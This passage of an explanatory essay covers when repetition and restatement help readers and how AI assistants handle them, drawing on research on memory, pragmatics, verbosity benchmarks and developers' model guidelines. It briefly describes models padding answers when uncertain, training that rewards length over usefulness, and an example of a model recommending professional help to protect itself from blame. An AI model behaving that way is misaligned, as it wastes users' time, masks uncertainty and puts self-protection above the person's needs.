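# When repetition and restatement help users, and how AI models should decide

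## What counts as repetition, and what can it do for a reader?

Repetition means giving the same information again, in the same words or different ones. Teachers, pilots and pharmacists do it on purpose, and AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude do it too, often for no obvious reason. Users complain about it, and developers have told the assistants to stop. But research on learning, second-language reading, accessibility and safety suggests that some readers would be worse off if assistants never repeated anything. Whether a repetition is worth including depends on what kind it is and who is reading.

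### The kinds of repetition

Suppose a woman tells an assistant that her doctor has prescribed an antibiotic, one capsule twice a day, and asks how to take it. The reply opens with an echo, which repeats her own words: "You're taking one capsule twice a day." It then gives the important instruction, "Stay upright for 30 minutes after each capsule." The next sentence, "Sit or stand, but don't lie down," is a restatement, which gives the same information in different words. After two paragraphs about missed doses and side effects, the reply repeats the instruction to stay upright word for word, which is verbatim repetition. It ends with a closing summary: "In short, two capsules a day, and no lying down for half an hour after either."

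That evening she asks whether she can take the second capsule at ten. The assistant says yes and, in this later turn, reminds her to stay up until half past ten. If her phone also reads the answers aloud while displaying them, it repeats every sentence in speech.

| Kind | Who said it first | How long ago | Same words? | Same channel? | Can she still see the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | The user | One message | Nearly | Yes | Yes |
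| Restatement | The assistant | One sentence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Verbatim repetition | The assistant | Two paragraphs | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Closing summary | The assistant | A whole answer | No | Yes | Perhaps by scrolling |
| Reminder in a later turn | The assistant | Hours | No | Yes | Only by scrolling back |
| Speech with text | The assistant | No gap | Yes | No | Yes |

The effect of a repetition depends a good deal on who made the statement first. *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue* (Walker, 1992) examines calls to a radio show about personal finance. One caller, Ray, asks whether his mother's income from a certificate of deposit stops him from claiming her as a dependent. Harry, the host, answers that it does. "It does," says Ray. Ray's remark adds no information to Harry's answer, but it shows Harry that Ray was listening and heard him correctly. A paraphrase is stronger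 evidence. When another caller answers "no" to a question about whether his wife's parents have other children, Harry replies that the wife is an only child, which shows how he understood the "no."

In both calls, the listener repeats the message, which helps the speaker tell whether the listener understood it. Read-back relies on this: the receiver of an instruction repeats it so that the sender can catch errors. An assistant that repeats its own sentence learns nothing about whether the user understood it.

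People repeat themselves and one another a lot. In *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning*, Walker later analyzed 55 calls to the same show and classed about 12% of all utterances as informationally redundant, even though airtime was limited. An utterance was redundant if something already said entailed, presupposed or implied its content.

### Redundancy as protection against error

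Redundancy is the part of a message that a reader could recover from the rest of it or already has. Engineers add it deliberately. Take a channel that carries single bits, each a 0 or a 1, and flips one bit in ten at random. A sender who transmits a bit once will get it wrong 10% of the time. If the sender transmits it three times and the receiver goes with the majority, the result is wrong only when the channel flips at least two of the three copies. There are three ways to flip exactly two and one way to flip all three, so the error rate is

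3(0.1)²(0.9) + (0.1)³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028, or 2.8%.

Sending three copies makes the message three times as long. Five copies would cut the error rate to about 0.9%. Two copies can reveal an error by disagreeing, but the receiver can't tell which one is right.

This arithmetic holds only if the errors are independent, and a reader's errors mostly aren't. If the woman takes "upright" to mean "on your feet", she will misread the second and third copies the same way. Suppose readers misunderstand a sentence 10% of the time, and half of those errors come from the wording and recur in every copy, while the other half are random slips of attention. Three verbatim copies then reduce the error rate only to about 5.8%, and no number of copies will bring it below 5%.

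Restating an instruction as "Sit or stand, but don't lie down" can help readers who didn't understand the original wording, because it avoids the word that confused them. This is the main argument for restatement over verbatim repetition. But new wording can cause new misunderstandings, and a reader may not realise that the two sentences are meant to say the same thing.

### Why are you telling me this again?

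Unlike a decoder, a person may wonder why something has been repeated. The philosopher H. P. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that people in conversation normally assume that they are cooperating and interpret remarks accordingly. One of the maxims he thought speakers follow is the maxim of quantity, which is to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. He compared this to helping someone repair a car. If the mechanic needs four screws, he expects the helper to hand him four, rather than two or six.

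When a speaker seems to break a conversational maxim, the hearer looks for an interpretation on which the speaker was still cooperating. Grice had doubts about the part of the maxim of quantity that forbids saying too much, since excess might only waste time. But he also saw that excess could mislead hearers, who may assume that the extra information has some particular point and look for it.

Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, tested how readers interpret remarks that tell them something they would already assume. They wrote 24 short stories about everyday activities. In one, John comes home with groceries and his roommate tells another roommate about the trip: "He paid the cashier!" Readers rated how often John usually pays, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Across the stories, ratings averaged 85.8 without such a remark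 and 72.4 with one. Many readers apparently reasoned that nobody would mention John's paying unless he sometimes didn't. When the story had already said that John was broke and seldom paid, the remark was informative, and it hardly changed the ratings.

Presentation made a difference. Kravtchenko and Demberg ran three versions, with 700 participants in each:

| How the remark appeared | Average rating without it | Average rating with it |
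|---|---|---|
| With an exclamation mark | 85.8 | 72.4 |
| After "Oh yeah, and" | 84.7 | 73.8 |
| With a plain full stop | 85.6 | 80.3 |

So readers look hardest for a hidden meaning when the speaker seems to have gone out of the way to say the obvious thing.

Not all readers infer something extra from a redundant sentence. In *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?*, Ryzhova and colleagues (2023) asked people to explain their ratings. Liu and Demberg (2026), in *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R*, used 1,056 of those explanations, from 193 people, to test a computer model of the reasoning. Half of the explanations showed the inference, 43% showed none, and in the rest people had considered the inference but rejected it. The share showing the inference ranged from 15% to 71% depending on the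 story, and people who scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning drew it more often. A writer therefore can't tell from the redundant sentence alone how a given reader will interpret it.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to an assistant's answers. The redundant facts in these stories came from general knowledge, and Kravtchenko and Demberg explicitly set aside the repetition of something already stated. The readers were also overhearing fictional characters rather than receiving advice. Still, a woman who reads "stay upright" and then "Important: don't lie down!" could make a similar mistake and conclude that these are separate rules, or that her own case is unusually dangerous. If the difference between the exclamation mark and the full stop holds for repeated advice, a plainly worded repeat is less likely to mislead her than an emphatic one.

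How people interpret extra words also depends on the speaker. Someone who hears "the tall cup" usually expects a shorter cup nearby, since otherwise "tall" would be unnecessary. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment in which Grodner and Sedivy tracked listeners' eyes as they followed spoken instructions. The experimenters introduced one speaker as having an impairment that affected language, and this speaker mislabelled objects and kept giving redundant descriptions. Listeners showed no sign of expecting a contrasting object with this speaker. The design doesn't separate the effect of the redundancy from that of the introduction or the mislabelling, but the result raises the possibility that users who get used to a long-winded assistant will stop looking for reasons behind what it repeats, even when there is a good one.

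### What the reader already has

Following Grice's maxim against telling people more than they need requires some idea of what they already know. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe this in terms of common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share and take each other to share. What one person says becomes common ground only when both have grounds for believing that the listener has understood it well enough for the purpose at hand. In British calls to directory enquiries, for instance, customers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, because an approximate number is useless.

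Clark and Brennan list four states that a listener may be in after a remark: she didn't notice it, noticed it but didn't hear it properly, heard it but didn't understand it, or understood it. Readers can be in similar states, which call for different responses. Someone who skipped a line only needs to see the same words again. Someone who read it carefully but misunderstood it needs different words, and someone who understood it needs nothing more. An assistant usually can't tell which state a reader is in. Its main evidence is the user's next message, if there is one.

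Text has an advantage over speech that Clark and Brennan call reviewability. A reader can go back to a written message, while speech fades. Many of the reasons to repeat things in speech are therefore weaker in text. Repetition can still help, because a reader won't scroll up for an earlier line unless she realises she needs it.

### Knowing something and having it in mind

Walker pointed out another problem with the advice not to tell people what they already know. It assumes that everything people know is always available to them for reasoning, and that they draw every conclusion that follows from it. In her example, someone on the way to work says to a companion, "Let's walk along Walnut St. It's shorter." The companion already knows it's shorter, but the reminder brings the fact to mind when it bears on the choice.

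Readers need to be reminded of facts because working memory, which holds and combines information while a person thinks, has so little room. The review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* estimates that it holds about four chunks, give or take one, for roughly 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them. A chunk is whatever the person treats as a single unit, so a familiar phrase takes up less room than a string of unfamiliar words.

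Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people remember word lists of different lengths and then tested them on a word chosen at random. Longer lists produced more errors, mostly because people gave another word from the same list; they very rarely gave a word from outside it. They tended to remember the words but confuse their places. Someone taking three medicines could plausibly make the same mistake, remembering every dose and every time but mixing up which dose goes with which time. Repeating each dose together with its time would then help more than repeating the doses alone.

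The distance between a statement and its repetition matters for the same reason. *Limited Attention and Discourse Structure* (Walker, 1995) analyses another call, in which Harry advises a caller to spread out her money, all of which is in six-month certificates. After they discuss her retirement investments, Harry repeats that he would like the certificates spread out and that they all run for six months, then adds that he doesn't like putting all his eggs in one basket. Walker argues that a listener must hold all the premises of an inference in working memory at once, and that the digression had pushed these out. She based this on transcripts, did not measure what listeners had in mind, and proposed reaction-time experiments to test it. If she is right, repeating a point after a long digression helps a reader more than repeating it in the next sentence, when the original is still fresh.

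A repeat refreshes working memory but also takes up some of its limited capacity. Cognitive load is the demand that a task or text places on working memory, and *Generative AI and cognitive load in education* (2026) divides it by source. Intrinsic load comes from the material and depends on what the learner already knows. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented. Germane load is the effort that builds lasting knowledge. A restatement that clarifies "upright" helps a reader who was puzzled by the word, but it only adds extraneous load for a reader who already understood it. According to *The Application of Cognitive Load Theory*, overloaded learners can become confused and frustrated, and their motivation drops. In some studies, people learn less when a lesson includes material they don't need, which is called the redundancy effect.

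### What a repeat costs

When people talk or write to each other, the effort of repeating themselves limits how much they do it. Clark and Brennan distinguish the speaker's effort in formulating and producing a message from the listener's effort in receiving and understanding it. A language model can add a paragraph with almost no effort, so nearly all the work falls on the reader.

One drawback of repetition is the time it takes to read. At 240 words a minute, a sixty-word summary takes fifteen seconds. If ninety out of a hundred readers had understood the answer without it, those ninety together spend more than twenty minutes reading a summary that might correct the other ten. That could be worthwhile for an answer about an antibiotic but not for a pasta recipe, so any sensible rule for deciding when to repeat has to weigh how likely an error is and how much harm it would do.

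The effect on a reader's attention is harder to measure. A reader has to work out whether a restatement adds anything new, which takes longer when it looks less like a repeat. Readers can also miss information that sits between repeats. The answer about the antibiotic makes its point about lying down four times. If the instruction to call the doctor about a rash appears only once, in the paragraph on side effects, a tired reader is more likely to miss it.

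## How much do AI assistants repeat themselves, and what are they told to do?

Most research on wordy assistants measures the length of their answers and doesn't separate repetition from other padding. It shows that assistants often write far more than a question requires. It is less clear how much of the excess is repetition, though the one detailed count suggests the share may be quite small.

### Answers longer than the question needs

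*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduced YapBench, a test of how much assistants write when a short answer would do. Of its 304 English prompts, 60 are empty or unclear, such as a row of full stops or the word "help", and the best reply to these is usually a brief request for clarification. Another 126 ask for a single fact, such as who wrote *1984*, and 118 ask for one line of code or one command.

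For each prompt the researchers wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical user. For "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" it is "Jupiter". A response's YapScore is the number of characters it uses beyond that:

YapScore = max(0, length of response − length of minimal answer).

"Jupiter" has 7 characters. "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." has 50, so it scores 43, and nearly all the extra text repeats the question. The researchers compare models by YapIndex, the average of a model's median scores on the three kinds of prompt. Using medians keeps a few very long answers from dominating the result.

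They tested 76 models, counting some twice because they ran them with and without extended reasoning. Every prompt began a new conversation with no standing instructions from a developer. Hidden reasoning and formatting symbols didn't count towards length. These are some of the results, in median excess characters:

| Model | Unclear prompts | Single facts | One line of code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
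| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427.0 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest score of all 76, and GLM-4.5 had the highest. Among the 57 entries with a known release date, newer models were slightly wordier (a correlation of 0.21). Models with close scores can't be ranked reliably, because the margin of error is about 17 points for GPT-5.2 and 29 for Claude Opus 4.5. The ranking covers the models of late 2025, which their makers have since replaced.

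The same model can be terse on one task and long-winded on another. GPT-5 typically went 8.5 characters over on factual questions but 272.5 over on unclear prompts, where it tended to guess what the user wanted. A model scores about 40 or 50 on a factual question if it answers in a full sentence that reuses the question's words, as in the Jupiter example. Much of what GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 added on those questions could therefore be repetition of the question. The extra text from the lowest-ranked models must include a lot more than that.

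Some of the published responses are clearly repetitive. One prompt asked for the command in Git (a tool programmers use to track changes to files) that displays the status of the working directory and staging area. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated the prompt's whole description of the command before giving the command itself, "git status". When asked who discovered penicillin, DeepSeek V3.2 credited Alexander Fleming in its second sentence, told the story through to the Nobel Prize, and then credited him again in a closing summary.

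Borisov and colleagues count all of this as excess. They list restating the prompt as unnecessary text, along with generic caveats and stock openings, and they penalize a repeated character as much as one that conveys new information. That's reasonable here, because the researchers chose prompts they thought a short answer could satisfy. When they kept disagreeing about what was sufficient, they rewrote or dropped the prompt.

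This choice also means that YapBench can't show when repetition is useful. The researchers deliberately left out prompts that people disagree about, which are often ones where one reader needs more help than another. They didn't test whether anybody understood the answers, and a test of single exchanges can't include a reminder in a later turn. They plan to add tasks where detail helps, such as teaching, so that a model can't score well just by being curt.

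### How much of the excess is repetition?

Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, looked at what the extra text contains. They first ran 12 models on 1,024 questions from each of five datasets, mostly of factual questions, and compared their answers with reference answers, many written by people. On questions taken from Google searches, the reference answers averaged 27 tokens (words or pieces of words) and GPT-4o mini's averaged 142.

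After reading 300 responses, they defined six categories of content. Two of the researchers then went through 500 more responses from ten models and marked which parts belonged to which category:

| Category | What it covers | Share of text |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal answer | A direct reply, whether right or wrong | About 42% |
| Additional information | Useful context that the user didn't ask for | About 21% |
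| Irrelevant information | Unrelated text, including runaway repeating patterns | About 18% |
| Explanation | The reasoning behind the answer | About 11.5% |
| Conversational text | Politeness and offers of further help | About 5.2% |
| Redundant information | Summaries and rephrasings of what the response has already said | About 2%, by subtraction |

The last figure is 100% minus the other five, so rounding could move it by a percentage point or two, but it would still be very low. In these answers, unrequested facts took up perhaps ten times as much space as restatement did.

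It probably understates the problem, though. Poddar and colleagues had switched on a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens it has already produced, so they were suppressing some of the repetition this category was meant to cover. The two annotators also disagreed most about redundant text, which was often mixed in with the answer and the additional information. And the category covers repetition within a response, so repeating the user's question may not count.

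Most of the models were small, and all are now old. Repeating the count on current models would take a lot of human reading, because automatic labelling worked badly. GPT-4o, given a detailed description of the categories, scored only 0.391 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the human labels.

The researchers also found that adding "Only provide the minimal answer" to a prompt cut the answer's length by about 60% on average, and "Answer briefly" cut it by about 38%. The shorter answers generally matched the reference answers better, but this was measured by shared wording, which doesn't show whether a reader would have understood them. When the researchers asked the model Gemma 2 to leave out conversational text, it sometimes dropped explanations and additional information too. An instruction to stop repeating things could have the same side effect, especially if a model treats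 it as a general request to be brief.

### Wordiness and uncertainty

Some repetition may reflect the model's uncertainty more than the reader's needs. In *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2025) describe how models tend to use too many words when they are uncertain, by repeating the question, giving an ambiguous answer or listing too many possibilities. They call this verbosity compensation and compare it to human hesitation. They found it in all 14 models and all five sets of questions they tested. Borisov and colleagues recount that GPT-4 did it about half the time on some tasks, even though the researchers had told the models to be concise.

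The wordy answers were less accurate than the concise ones, and the gap didn't shrink as models became more capable. The models also showed more uncertainty when they gave wordy answers. Zhang and colleagues reduced verbosity compensation by replacing a model's wordy responses with responses from other models. For Mistral on the Qasper dataset, it fell from 63.81% to 16.16%.

These findings suggest that when an assistant repeats a question before answering it, the repetition may be a weak sign that it doesn't know the answer, though a user might reasonably assume that it does. They don't show that uncertainty causes the extra words, since a hard question could produce both. Deleting the repeated question would save the user some reading but wouldn't make the answer more reliable.

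### How training can reward length

Assistants probably give long answers partly because of how developers train them. In a common method, judges, who may be people or other models, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, and then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the judges tend to prefer the longer of two equally good answers, which is called length bias, the reward model can learn that preference and pass it on to the assistant.

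Training can also amplify it. In a standard set-up, if the reward model gives a long answer the score *r*ₗ and a short one the score *r*ₛ, the predicted chance that a judge prefers the long one is

P(long preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₗ − *r*ₛ)).

Suppose two answers are equally good, but judges choose the longer one 60% of the time. A reward model that matches their choices scores the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers usually combine the reward with a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from the assistant's original behaviour. The mathematically best trade-off multiplies the original odds of writing the longer answer by e^(0.41/β), which is about 58 if β is 0.1.

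So an assistant that used to write the long version half the time would now write it about 98% of the time, or about 88% with a stronger penalty (β = 0.2). Real training may stop well short of the best trade-off, but a mild preference among judges can still lead an assistant to write the long version almost always.

Borisov and colleagues review the direct evidence for length bias, most of which dates from 2023 and 2024. Shen and colleagues found that reward models can learn to score longer responses higher even when the added text doesn't help. Saito and colleagues found a similar bias toward longer responses when GPT-4 acted as the judge. Chiang and Lee used arithmetic questions whose answers were already stated in the prompt. Models trained on human feedback still wrote out long calculations and sometimes introduced errors. When GPT-4 judged the answers, it tended to prefer the long ones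 even when they were wrong and a short alternative was right.

It is less clear whether length bias encourages repetition in particular. A closing summary lengthens an answer with little risk of adding a new factual mistake, so summaries should become more common if judges reward length itself. But Hu and colleagues argued in 2024 that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. A pure repeat adds almost none, so on that account training would encourage extra facts more than restatement. Poddar and colleagues' content categories fit this second account better, because additional information was common in the answers they labelled and redundancy was rare.

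More recent evidence on length bias is indirect. Newer models are slightly wordier on YapBench, which could reflect length bias or a deliberate choice of style by developers. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements, includes a May update to GPT-5.5 Instant in which OpenAI promised fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses. In October, OpenAI made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise for people on its free and cheapest plans. The announcements don't explain why the answers had been too long. Still, these corrections suggest that models tended to write overly long answers even in late 2026, although researchers had had ways to correct for length bias for several years.

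### OpenAI's rules against repetition

OpenAI has also tried to discourage repetition through written rules. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, has a section on being thorough but efficient. It lists reasons for longer answers, such as being informative and giving the user something ready to use, like a complete email. It also warns against uninformative or redundant text, which wastes the user's time and the developer's money, since developers generally pay by the token.

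The section then tells the assistant to avoid repeating "substantial parts of the user's request" or information it has already given in the conversation. In the example, a user asks how to define a custom Markdown renderer (a program that turns lightly marked-up text into formatted pages) in Python. The assistant begins by explaining how to install the required library. The user then asks for an example that applies custom preprocessing to blocks of code. The good response goes straight to the code, while the bad one repeats the installation instructions.

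The example is sensible because the installation instructions are in the previous message, the user has moved on to a new request, and someone who hasn't installed the library will soon get an error message. If any of those things were different, the answer might be too. For example, a user who comes back a week later on a new computer could use a reminder.

OpenAI similarly instructed its models to avoid repeating the user's prompt in voice conversations, and generally to keep redundant phrases and ideas to a minimum. In the example, a user mentions being out walking the dog and talking to a neighbour. The good response is a hope that the dog is having a great day. The bad one begins with how great it is that the user is walking the dog and talking to the neighbour. Few people would miss that sentence, but the rule as worded also covers ideas the listener might want to hear twice, and repetition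 can help more in speech than in text. The example gives little guidance on how to handle information such as a set of directions.

OpenAI made both rules guidelines, the weakest of the document's five levels of authority for instructions. The assistant could set a guideline aside without an explicit request if the context showed that the user would want something else. If someone wrote "I keep losing track of which step I'm on," for example, that would be reason enough to repeat the steps. But the assistant had to recognise the need for repetition itself, and the examples only showed repeats that it should have left out.

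### From rules to judgement

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It organises the guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company was retiring most of its detailed style guidance and wanted style to adapt to what people prefer. The rules on repeating installation steps and remarks about dogs are detailed style guidance, so they may well have been removed. OpenAI also acknowledged that its models don't yet fully follow the document, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

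The change reverses part of an argument OpenAI made a year earlier. In the 2025 version, the company said that a model could in theory work out many of these details from general principles. It wrote them down anyway, because working them out during every conversation was impractical and made the model less predictable. More capable models make this more practical, but predictability is still some reason to write the details down, because a developer who knows that the assistant won't repeat itself can design a product around that.

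Adapting to people's preferences should work well for users who find repetition annoying, since they can say so. It helps less when someone has misread an instruction without knowing it. The woman with the antibiotic who thinks "upright" means "on your feet" has no reason to ask for a restatement, and she might say she prefers short answers.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and objected that some of what OpenAI removed was more than style. His example was the instruction to love humanity, but the objection arguably applies to repetition too, since stating a dose twice can affect whether a patient takes the right amount. Mowshowitz also described several new pages on using context, such as what a model remembers from earlier chats, which include advice to work that information in silently or naturally where possible. Under that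 advice, a model that remembers someone is new to Python could explain an extra step without first reminding them that they're a beginner.

*Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to think and behave. The company generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. It accepts that rules are more predictable and make breaches easier to spot, and it thinks they make most sense when mistakes would be very serious. But rules can't cover every situation, and Anthropic also believes that training a model to follow even a narrow rule can change its broader character. In its example, a model that learns to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person, might come to care more about protecting itself from blame than about the user.

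A flat ban on repetition could go wrong in the same way. A model trained to withhold a second explanation from a confused user might learn that being brief matters more than being understood. Nobody seems to have tested this for repetition. If the argument holds, developers who want less repetition should train models on the reasons and exceptions as well as the rule.

OpenAI's latest models suggest that an assistant can also say too little. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. In its announcement, collected by Releasebot, it said that both do better than their predecessors on demanding tasks while generating fewer output tokens. Their answers aren't necessarily shorter, because output tokens can include hidden reasoning. The same day, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted a few complaints that Astra's way of communicating could be confusing.

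He quoted an example from Theo Browne, who tried the model before its release. Browne asked it to make a new level for the video game *Outer Wilds*. Two hours later it stopped to ask which of two video files, with names like "24_p11.mp4", one of its internal reviewers was writing to. Browne had never heard of either file. The question was short and repeated nothing, but Browne needed to know what the files were for and how they related to the level before he could answer it.

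## When does repetition help people learn and remember?

Browne needed a few facts only long enough to answer one question, but a student usually needs to remember an explanation until an exam. Repetition achieves this only under certain conditions. Rereading the explanation immediately, returning to it after a delay, and trying to recall it without looking are all called repetition, but they have quite different effects.

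### Reading it again straight away

In *The limited benefits of rereading educational texts*, Callender and McDaniel (2009) had people read textbook chapters or a Scientific American article once or twice, then gave them the kinds of tests students take in courses, including multiple-choice questions. Across four experiments, an immediate second reading made little or no difference to test scores.

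MacLeod, Bianchi and MacLeod, in *Online Studying and Restudying Text Versus Video*, discuss two possible reasons why rereading sometimes doesn't help. Rawson suggested that Callender and McDaniel's readers had skimmed the text the second time. Phillips and colleagues, who also found no benefit from rereading, interrupted people to ask whether they were concentrating, and found that their minds wandered more during the second reading. Someone reading a restatement directly below the original could also skim it or let their mind wander.

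Immediate rereading can still help in the short term. Rawson and Kintsch gave undergraduates a 1,730-word text about carbon sequestration. On an immediate test, students who had read it twice in a row did better than those who had read it once. On a test two days later, students who had waited a week between readings did best. Greving and Richter (2021), in *Beyond the Distributed Practice Effect*, put the benefit of delayed rereading at 0.73 and 0.53 standard deviations in Rawson and Kintsch's work and 0.56 in a later study by Rawson.

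Some readers also use a second reading to look for what they missed. Reading Rockets' *Don't Confuse Reading Comprehension and Learning* describes research in which rereaders paid more attention to causal connections, with the largest gains among good readers, who had a clearer idea of what to look for.

### Coming back to it later

People usually remember material better when they spread their study over separate occasions than when they study for the same total time in one sitting. Psychologists call this the spacing effect. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks*, collected 271 comparisons and found that people recalled 47.3% of the material after spaced study and 36.7% after continuous study. Spacing made no difference or reduced recall in only 12 of the comparisons.

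Those averages are little help in deciding where to put a summary in an answer, because any gap of a second or more counted as spacing, so even a repeat two sentences later would qualify. Most of the experiments also used word lists or word pairs and tested people the same day. When the test came a day later, lengthening the gap by about a day improved recall more than lengthening it by a few minutes.

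The best gap between study and review depends on how long the learner needs to remember. Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, taught 1,354 people 32 obscure facts, such as which European nation eats the most spicy Mexican food (Norway). Everyone practised until they answered each question correctly once. They reviewed the facts 0 to 105 days later and took a final test 7, 35, 70 or 350 days after the review.

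| Time from review to test | Estimated best gap before the review | Gap as a share of that time | Improvement in recall over no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 days | 43% | 10% |
| 35 days | 8 days | 23% | 59% |
| 70 days | 12 days | 17% | 111% |
| 350 days | 27 days | 8% | 77% |

The last column uses the best of the gaps that the researchers actually tried. They also fitted a curve to the results:

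recall = *A*(0.011*t* + 1)^−*R*

Here *t* is the number of days since the review, *A* is how much people can recall immediately after it, and *R* is how fast they forget. Both *A* and *R* depend on the gap before the review, *g*, in days:

*A* = 0.76 + 0.24e^(−0.017*g*)

*R* = 1 + 0.092[ln(*g* + 1) − 3.453]²

A longer gap lowers *A*, so people leave the review session knowing slightly less. But it also lowers *R*, the rate of forgetting, until the gap reaches about 31 days, after which *R* rises again. Slower forgetting matters more when the test is far away, so the best gap grows with the delay.

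In the review session, people tried to answer each question twice and saw the correct answer each time. The experiment therefore shows when to practise recall, and the timing might be different for rereading. *Distributed rereading can hurt the spacing effect in text memory* (2008) describes an experiment on rereading, with a test two days after the second reading. Students who waited four days between readings remembered more than those who reread at once, but a gap of three and a half weeks didn't bring the same advantage.

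*The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning* (Mawson and Kang, 2025) reviews several explanations for the spacing effect. People may pay less attention to something they have just seen. A repeat after a gap may prompt them to recall the first occasion, which strengthens the memory. Or they may store the information differently after a gap, which gives them more ways to recall it.

Their meta-analysis of 22 reports from real classrooms found that spacing study sessions at least a day apart had an average benefit of 0.54 standard deviations. *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (Murray, Horner and Göbel, 2025) found a smaller benefit in mathematics, 0.28 overall and 0.24 when the material was part of a course. Results can also differ between similar courses. Hendrick (2026), in the March issue of *The Monthly Dispatch*, describes a study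 that added spaced questions to quizzes in introductory university science and mathematics courses. The questions clearly helped in calculus, but results across the other courses were mixed.

### Recalling it from memory

Trying to recall something, known as retrieval practice, can strengthen the memory more than reading it again, even if nobody corrects the answer. In the best-known demonstration, *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) gave 180 students a short passage about the sun or sea otters and four periods of five to ten minutes. One group studied the passage in all four periods. Another studied it in the first three and used the fourth to write down everything they could remember. A third group studied it in the first period and used each of the other three to write down what they remembered, without seeing the passage again.

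| How students spent the four periods | Average number of readings | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after 1 week | Predicted memory (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study, study, study, study | 14.2 | 83% | 40% | 4.8 |
| Study, study, study, recall | 10.3 | 78% | 56% | 4.2 |
| Study, recall, recall, recall | 3.4 | 71% | 61% | 4.0 |

The students who had read the passage 14 times did best after five minutes and worst after a week. An earlier experiment with 120 students compared one extra study period with one attempt at recall. Students who restudied scored higher after five minutes (81% to 75%), but those who attempted recall scored higher after two days (68% to 54%) and after a week (56% to 42%).

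Rereading does better on immediate tests partly because people see everything again, whereas people practising recall only go over what they can remember. Karpicke (2025, *Retrieval-based learning*) points out that this biases the comparison towards rereading, which makes the advantage of recall practice after a week more impressive. He also distinguishes the direct effect of recall on memory from an indirect one, in which learners and teachers see from a failed attempt what to go over again.

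Questions help people remember more when they have to produce the answer than when they only have to recognise it, according to the meta-analysis *The effect of testing versus restudy on retention*. In a comparison of only 26 children in *Retrieval practice enhances learning in real primary school settings*, those who tested themselves scored 67.7% and those who reread scored 41.3%. Spacing made almost no difference in the same study.

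The evidence is weaker for skills and understanding than for facts. Murray and colleagues found only seven studies that compared testing with restudying in mathematics. The average benefit of testing was 0.18 standard deviations, and the true effect could plausibly be zero. In four primary-school studies by Fieke Ophuis-Cox, covered in Hendrick's May issue, retrieval practice reliably improved memory for facts but had less clear effects on comprehension and application. In medical education, *A Systematic Review of Spaced Repetition, Retrieval Practice, and Academic Performance* associates both methods with better results, but its reviewers judged none of the controlled trials to be at low risk of bias.

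### Why rereading feels effective

At the end of the first session, Roediger and Karpicke asked the students how well they would remember the passage in a week. The last column of the results shows their answers. The students who had only read the passage were the most confident, but they remembered the least a week later.

This is probably because a familiar text is easy to read, and people mistake that ease for having learned it. But the students took the test a week later without the text in front of them. Trying to recall the passage gave the other students a more realistic preview of the test, because they noticed what they couldn't remember.

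Rereading can still help people judge which texts they understand better. In *The rereading effect*, Rawson, Dunlosky and Thiede (2000) had people read several texts once or twice, rate how well they understood each one and then take a test. The ratings matched the scores more closely among people who had read the texts twice. This is compatible with overconfidence, because a student can correctly judge that she understands photosynthesis better than cell division while overestimating how much of either she'll remember next week.

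A user's reaction to an AI assistant's closing summary is therefore poor evidence of whether the summary helped. It may make a student feel ready for an exam without improving her preparation.

### New wording, summaries and previews

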